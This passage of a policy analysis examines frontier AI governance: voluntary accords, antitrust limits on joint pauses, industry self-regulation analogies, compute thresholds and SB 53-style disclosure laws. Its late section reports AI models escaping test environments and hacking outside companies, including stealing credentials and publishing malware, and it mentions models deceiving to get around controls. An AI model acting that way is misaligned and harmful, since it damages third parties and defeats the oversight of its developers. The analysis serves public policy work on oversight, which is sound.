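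Wheeler (2026), a former telecommunications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and under the Accord the audited companies write that standard. Amodei signed for Anthropic but called the Accord only "a start". Limited coverage is another weakness. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but are not among the six signatories, and no Chinese developer signed.

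The Accord also does little to build trust between competitors. Auditors report to each company's own board, so Anthropic would not learn of a clean report on OpenAI unless OpenAI published it. In Gan's model, an audit does not reduce the reward for arriving first either.

### One company's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise on its own. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. The company would pause if a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place.

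In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

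The argument about rivals is a prisoner's dilemma, and it may well be correct. But the same argument could have been made in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer. Competitors now have less reason to believe any similar promise. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this also gives them less reason to slow down in response to one.

Anthropic later slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The essay also proposed legislation for all frontier developers.

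The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or at most about 7% of the delay's length. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, and its decision does not bind other developers. The estimate comes from a model and measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or easier to control, the delay could be more useful than the estimate suggests.

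### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If slowing down alone achieves so little, the leading companies could try slowing down together. In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In the same post, he refused them a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", but such an agreement could be illegal without one.

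The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some kinds without asking whether they did any good. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Executives who make them can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court set out in three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

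1. The party challenging the agreement must show that it substantially harms competition.
2. The companies may answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefit.

Public safety does not fit easily into the second step. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and produce dangerous buildings, essentially a race to the bottom. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a court could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself was harmful. AI developers defending a joint pause would have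 to distinguish their case from this one.

There are also good reasons to be suspicious of voluntary agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls under the label of joint research. The carmakers settled without a trial. Competitors who meet to discuss safety can agree to limit their safety work, and a pause negotiated by the leading AI companies could protect their lead over smaller ones.

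Antitrust law still allows much cooperation. Developers can usually share information about accidents, work out common tests and write technical standards, as long as they don't use this work to exclude competitors or coordinate prices and output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the participants notify the government. Standards organisations have similar protection. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and each may slow down on its own. The Accord's meetings on standards therefore carry much less legal risk than an agreed release date or a shared cap on research compute. It is uncertain how a court would treat such a cap, and the threat of triple damages may be enough to deter companies from trying one.

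### Self-policing in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. American producers responded with a program called Responsible Care, which their trade association made a condition of membership in 1989. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals and planning for emergencies. At first they assessed their own progress, without outside inspection or explicit penalties for poor performance.

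King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using data on thousands of plants from 1987 to 1996. The data came from toxic emissions reports required by federal law, not from the programme itself. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms with higher emissions were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The study concluded that without sanctions, firms could benefit from the programme's reputation without improving their performance.

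Since dirtier firms chose to join, members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of decline at that rate.

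*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found a very different result for accidents, estimating that Responsible Care reduced their likelihood by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, AI developers may police themselves reasonably well against failures that embarrass them, such as a model that hacks a customer, but badly against risks that mostly harm others.

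### What the nuclear operators added

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island convinced American nuclear utilities that another accident at any plant could close them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Joseph Rees described how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a case study based largely on interviews and industry documents.

INPO sent teams to every plant, usually for about two weeks. The teams, which included experienced staff from other utilities, compared the plant with detailed standards and graded it. The institute kept its reports from the public but revealed the grades at a meeting of the utilities' heads, so a chief executive with a badly run plant had to face peers who knew its grade. The industry's mutual insurer also took INPO's assessments into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down, served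 as a backstop.

Peer pressure was not always enough in the US nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised senior management at the utility, and the utility's top executives soon left.

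Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is unclear how much of this drop INPO caused. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and since every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, there were no non-members to compare them with. The improvement was large, but the evidence for INPO is weaker in design than the evidence against early Responsible Care.

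| | Early Responsible Care | INPO | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | The company itself | Visiting teams, including staff of other utilities | Internal teams and an outside auditor |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | The heads of all member utilities | The company's own board |
| Cost of a bad result | No explicit penalty | Pressure from peers and the insurer | No explicit penalty |
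| Regulator's power | Could enforce pollution law, but not the codes | Could close a plant | The June order creates no power to block a model |

The Accord improves on early Responsible Care by requiring an outside check, and the chemical industry added outside certification in the 2000s. The signatories could come closer to INPO's model by sharing their audit results with one another and agreeing on consequences for bad ones, though antitrust law would limit those consequences.

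Copying INPO completely would be harder. Nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so a utility lost little by showing everything it knew to an engineer from another utility. The two companies shared a reputation and did not compete with each other. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see research that is very valuable to OpenAI, so AI developers would probably need inspectors who work for none of their competitors.

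## Which developers and models should the rules cover?

A law can bind developers that would never sign a voluntary accord, but legislators must first decide which ones to bind. They usually do this with a coverage threshold. A threshold that is too high lets competitors below it skip precautions that covered developers must take, while one that is too low makes universities and small companies bear costs for risks they hardly contribute to.

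### Five laws and bills

Three American states have adopted nearly identical thresholds. California acted first with *California SB 53* (2025). New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then rewrote it through *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); the governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

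The European Union's AI Act is older and much broader, with separate rules for general-purpose models. Three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that would replace state laws (called preemption) with one national standard for transparency, audits and incident reports.

| Law or bill | Status | Compute threshold | Which developers have the heavier duties |
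| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025, in effect since 1 January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025, final version 27 March 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | 10^26 | Same as California |
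| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 and enforcement since August 2026 | 10^25 | Any company offering a model above the threshold |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees | 10^26 | Large: over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

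An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion of them. The heavier duties are mainly to publish a safety framework and report on catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act's top tier also requires assessments by government-licensed private bodies.

The European threshold is less rigid than the American ones. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", but its developer can try to show otherwise. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category because of its abilities or its number of users.

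### How to estimate training compute

A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

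training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 10^26 operations if the model has about 1.1 trillion parameters (10^26 / (6 × 15 trillion)). With the same text, a model reaches the European threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold and below the American one.

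Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula for training compute should count only those. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Counting all its parameters would give a figure 18 times as high and wrongly put V3 above the threshold.

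An outsider who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a hundred thousand chips would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

### Why legislators chose compute

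More training compute tends to produce a more capable model. Developers also have to plan their compute before training begins, so they can know in advance whether a law with a compute threshold will apply to them. Testing a model's capabilities measures danger more directly, but it can only be done once the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues add in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) that compute is essential to training, that outsiders can verify afterwards how much was used, and that its cost keeps small companies and academics out of the law's reach.

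They propose using the threshold as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler had reached much the same conclusion in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support. The argument for a filter is still sound, within limits, because examining a harmless model wastes some effort but doesn't deprive people of its use, as a ban would.

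Training-compute thresholds have covered few developers so far. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. It projected about 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. These figures are uncertain because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

### Where compute and danger come apart

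Training methods improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If the eight-month rate continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations three years later using about 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold of 10^25. If halving took 14 months, the developer would need about 1.7 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold.

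Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit laboratory, made this her main criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In one of her examples, a 2024 Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model from 2023. By the formula above, the smaller model took about a fifth of the compute. Hooker concluded that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed threshold to work.

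Distillation is a more direct way around the threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The New York State Senate's original RAISE bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment dropped this clause. The European law counts compute used to generate artificial training data, which captures part of the compute used for distillation, but the American definitions do not mention it.

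Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, is a smaller problem for the law than for anyone checking compliance. All four American texts count it toward total training compute. But much of its compute goes into producing the attempts, which the simple formula does not capture, so an outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from could underestimate the total by a wide margin. When xAI presented Grok 4 in 2025, its chart showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into the first stage of training.

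None of these thresholds counts the compute a model uses once it is running. Many models give better answers when they can reason for longer or make several attempts, so a user with enough chips can get better results than one would expect from the model's training compute. Better training methods also make models more capable for a given amount of training compute. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than OpenAI's earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5.

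Governor Gavin Newsom used a version of this argument in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that also set a threshold of 10^26 operations. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The bills' different requirements may partly explain the change, since SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and covering the wrong model therefore does less harm.

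### Should the threshold rise or fall?

A compute threshold has to fall as training methods improve if it is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, but it has to rise as everyone uses more compute if it is meant to cover only the leading developers. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25. Many of these would be well behind the frontier.

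The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances usually justify lower thresholds, which only Congress could enact. The restriction protects small companies from an agency that keeps extending its reach, but if someone found a much cheaper way to train dangerous models, the department would have to wait for a new law.

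Amendments made to California's SB 53 in response to its opponents raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its compute threshold itself.

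A threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule covering every model whose training run was at least a tenth the size of the largest so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker favours thresholds that adjust over time, combined with other measures of risk. But under a relative threshold, coverage depends on rivals' training runs, which are often secret, so a developer might not know whether the law applied until after it had started training.

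How much a developer gains in a race by staying just below the threshold depends on what the law demands of its rivals above it. It gains little if they only have to publish a document, but it gains three months if they have to wait that long before training. A threshold that is good enough for a disclosure duty may therefore leave out far too many developers when the rule is meant to limit the pace of development.

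### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment. Instead of individual models, they would regulate companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company conducts its research, protects its systems and uses its models internally. A company-wide rule would cover all of this, and a developer could not escape it by dividing its compute differently between training and use.

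The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) was warier of thresholds based on a developer's size, since a small new company can build a powerful model. Among measures based on cost, it preferred training compute, provided that lawmakers combined it with other measures. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended the use of spending as a threshold in the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He said a spending threshold would limit the rules to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leave start-ups alone.

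The bill combines the two approaches: it covers only developers that have trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations and that meet both the revenue and the spending conditions. Four hypothetical developers show how this differs from the state laws. The first three have each trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Heavier state duties? | FRONTIER Act tier |
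| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, sells a popular product | $600 million | $800 million | $700 million | Yes | None |
| B, has just begun selling | $50 million | $60 million | $3 billion | No | Large |
| C, does only research | $0 | $0 | $12 billion | No | None |
| D, trains many models below 10^26 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | No | None |

Developer C is the most worrying case for a race, because it can devote all its resources to speed and has no customers to lose after an accident. Such a developer is plausible. When Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said that its first product would be superintelligence. A company like that could spend billions before it earned anything. Congress could cover developer C by making either revenue or spending sufficient, and developer D by dropping the requirement for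 a single large model.

The laws also differ in how quickly they cover a growing developer. In the three states, a developer whose revenue passes $500 million in February does not become "large" until the following January. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate both amounts on the first of every month. Once the law had been in force for a while, it would also give a newly covered developer 90 days to publish its safety framework. In an 18-month takeoff, like the one in Gan's model, a delay of almost a year would be a serious defect.

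### Do companies stay small to avoid a law?

Size thresholds have long been used in other fields, and companies respond to them. Many French labour rules, including the duty to set up a works council, apply from 50 employees, and France has unusually many firms with 49. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the rules are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss is 3.4% of national income because French wages do not easily fall to compensate. If wages were fully flexible, it would be 1.3%.

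Gourio and Roys (2014) studied the same threshold in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* and found a much smaller effect. In their model, crossing the threshold costs a firm about one year of an average employee's salary, and abolishing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. Both studies clearly show firms crowding below 50 employees, but the estimated economic cost depends heavily on the model.

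Some of the crowding may come from underreporting. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), of France's statistical office, found a much sharper break at 50 employees in firms' tax declarations than in payroll records, apparently because some firms reported fewer employees than they had. AI developers calculate their own training compute, so a regulator that relies on their figures could have the same problem.

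American securities law provides another case. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced costly checks on companies' financial controls, and regulators gave relief to companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies stayed below this threshold by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) used the clustering of companies below several such thresholds to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value.

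AI developers probably have less reason to stay small. A French workshop can remain at 49 employees for decades, while an AI company whose revenue triples every year spends little time just below $500 million. Few would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. The compute threshold is easier to evade because it applies to each model separately. A developer could stop one training run at 9 × 10^25 operations and make up the difference with distillation or longer reasoning. This might tempt a company that is catching up, but hardly a leader whose models are already far above the threshold.

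Spending thresholds can discourage developers from spending on security and evaluation. The FRONTIER Act counts both, along with training costs, as AI development spending. A developer that has spent $9.9 billion over 36 months and has enough revenue for the top tier could therefore enter it by hiring more safety testers. Excluding security and evaluation from the total would remove the problem, but accountants would then have to decide which researchers were working on safety.

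## Does making developers publish their safety practices change what they do?

Developers above the thresholds in California, New York or Illinois may still train any model they like, as fast as they like. Their main new obligation is to document their safety practices and disclose them. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "very light-touch" for this reason. Such a duty can slow a race only if the information changes what the developer, a customer, a regulator or a rival does.

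### From safety framework to incident report

SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), set the pattern for the other American texts. Its duties follow a model from planning to accident:

1. A large developer publishes a safety framework. This explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does when it finds them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
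2. When it releases a model, the developer publishes a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.
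4. A developer reports a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework but sets no minimum level of safety. The requirement makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little. The developer can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how little a developer could promise.

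The state laws are nearly identical apart from their audits, protections for staff and deadlines for reporting incidents (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*; Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The EU Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, takes a different approach.

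| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU Code | FRONTIER Act, section 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public, from 2028 | Public summary only where necessary | Public |
| Report at release | Public | Public | Public | Full report to the EU's AI Office, public summary only where necessary | Public |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
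| Risk from internal use | Quarterly summary | Quarterly summary | Quarterly summary | Part of the full report | Quarterly summary |
| Whistleblowers | Protects risk staff | No protection | Protects risk staff | Treats non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture | No protection in this section |
| Who holds the unredacted text | Developer | Developer | Developer | AI Office | Commerce Department and developer |

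The Code requires developers to disclose far more to the regulator than to the public. A developer's report to the AI Office must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and say under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also outlines how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, which a company would not want its competitors to see.

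All four American texts let developers redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but developers must describe and justify each redaction. The state laws require developers to keep the full text for five years but not to send it to anyone, so an official reading the public version cannot easily tell whether a redaction is excessive. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

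### Who may speak up

Employees often know about a problem before any report is due. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

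However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed the group. An engineer on a training team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts but may not protect those who report dangerous acts that are legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to the press.

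Illinois copied California's definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsors that had a separate section against retaliation for employees who reported violations of federal AI law. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### How publication could slow a race, or speed it up

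Customers and the public can punish a developer once they know it is careless. A developer that cuts safety to arrive first then loses some sales, which directly reduces the gain from speed. But this works only if people can compare companies and care about the harm in question. They are less likely to care when the victims of an accident would not be customers.

Regulators can use information that customers ignore. A developer may use a new model to speed up its own research for months before the public hears of it, and the quarterly summaries are the only American requirement designed to reveal this while it is happening. But they don't slow developers down until an official acts on them, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, has no power under SB 53 to stop a model.

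Disclosure might also reassure rivals that a firm isn't racing in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that does so gains a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firm's top speed and L is how long its progress stays hidden. If safety research moves at half the top speed and progress stays hidden for six months, until the firm's release report appears, the lead equals three months of work at top speed. The quarterly summaries would reveal the progress sooner, but they are confidential, so the current laws do very little to build trust between competitors.

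Publication can also make a race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that learns a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. A release report that summarises dangerous capabilities shows how advanced a developer is as well as how careful. News of a rival's carelessness could also lower standards. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

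A legislature worried about this could make developers publish their safety practices but send detailed capability results only to the regulator, which is roughly how the EU Code works. However, outsiders then could not check whether the practices suit the capabilities.

### What developers have published

Before any of these duties took effect, developers often published safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before its safety report, and xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4 that summer. SB 53 has made a modest change by prohibiting such delays for models above its threshold.

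Voluntary openness was declining at the time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scores developers on 100 indicators, including training data, compute and risk testing. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because some of the fall comes from new indicators and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The index suggests that the large developers score in the middle because a low score would embarrass them and a high one would bring little benefit. If so, public pressure discourages extreme secrecy but gives developers little reason to be more open than their competitors.

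The quality of safety frameworks was also low. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52%. Few developers specified the capability level at which they would pause development, the commitment that matters most in a race.

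Vague frameworks are hard to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had classed as high-risk for hacking. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that these applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and said the wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could not have made the accusation without the published framework. But only the state attorney general can take such a case to court, and developers can rewrite ambiguous wording in their own frameworks.

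How strictly California reads these documents will matter outside the state. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 a year after it passed, that the state's choices in implementing the law affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office, so outside researchers can read only the public summaries and cannot judge how well a signatory complies.

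### Models that got out of their tests

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that it had been hacked. Nearly a week later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, having broken out of a test environment, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. This was the models' second breakout, and OpenAI's staff did not know about it until Hugging Face announced the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

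Just over a week after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic said models it was testing had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026)). The models had been told they had no internet access, but by accident they did. According to the technology magazine Stuff, one model took credentials and data from a real company's database, and another published malicious software that a security firm downloaded and ran.

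Meta reported a similar case in early August. One of its models, told to attack a fictitious company, broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta blamed a contractor, Irregular, for leaving internet access open during the test, and Anthropic said the same misconfiguration caused its three cases. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is developing new testing standards.

SB 53 did not require any of these public announcements. Incident reports under the law go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law. The definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out most of what happened. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. A developer must also report a model that uses deception to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen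 in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's breakout might qualify, depending on how the models escaped, but an accidental internet connection probably would not.

The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act exempts the testing of models before they go on the market, so the deadline may not have applied. Even if it had, the report would have gone to the AI Office.

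The FRONTIER Act would cover more, because it counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody gets hurt, though it does not define the term. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on the institute's own scale for loss of control. If the Commerce Department also counted such cases as loss of control, developers would have 72 hours to report each one confidentially.

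A short deadline would not have exposed Anthropic's cases any earlier, because the time limit starts only when the developer learns of an incident. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but all involved a lack of monitoring. A law that requires developers to report incidents but not to look for them slightly favours developers that don't look. The EU Code partly corrects this by requiring signatories to search for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report them.

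The victim's announcement seems to have had more effect than any legal duty. It alerted OpenAI, and Anthropic then reported what it had found in a review of its past cybersecurity tests. The order of events suggests that one company's disclosure led others to check their records, although Anthropic may have started its review earlier.

Afterwards, members of Congress demanded testimony (OECD, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, 2026). OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). It may have wanted its rivals to face the same duty to disclose, having just suffered from its own disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted developers to be required to disclose the instructions they gave their agents and the steps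 the agents took in cyber incidents (Info-Tech Research Group, *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*, 2026). Other developers would learn much more about what to fix from those details than from the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires.

### Factories, water suppliers and restaurants

AI transparency laws are too new for anyone to know whether they make accidents less common, but governments have used disclosure in other industries for decades. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster. American factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures for each plant, but the inventory doesn't limit releases.

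Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

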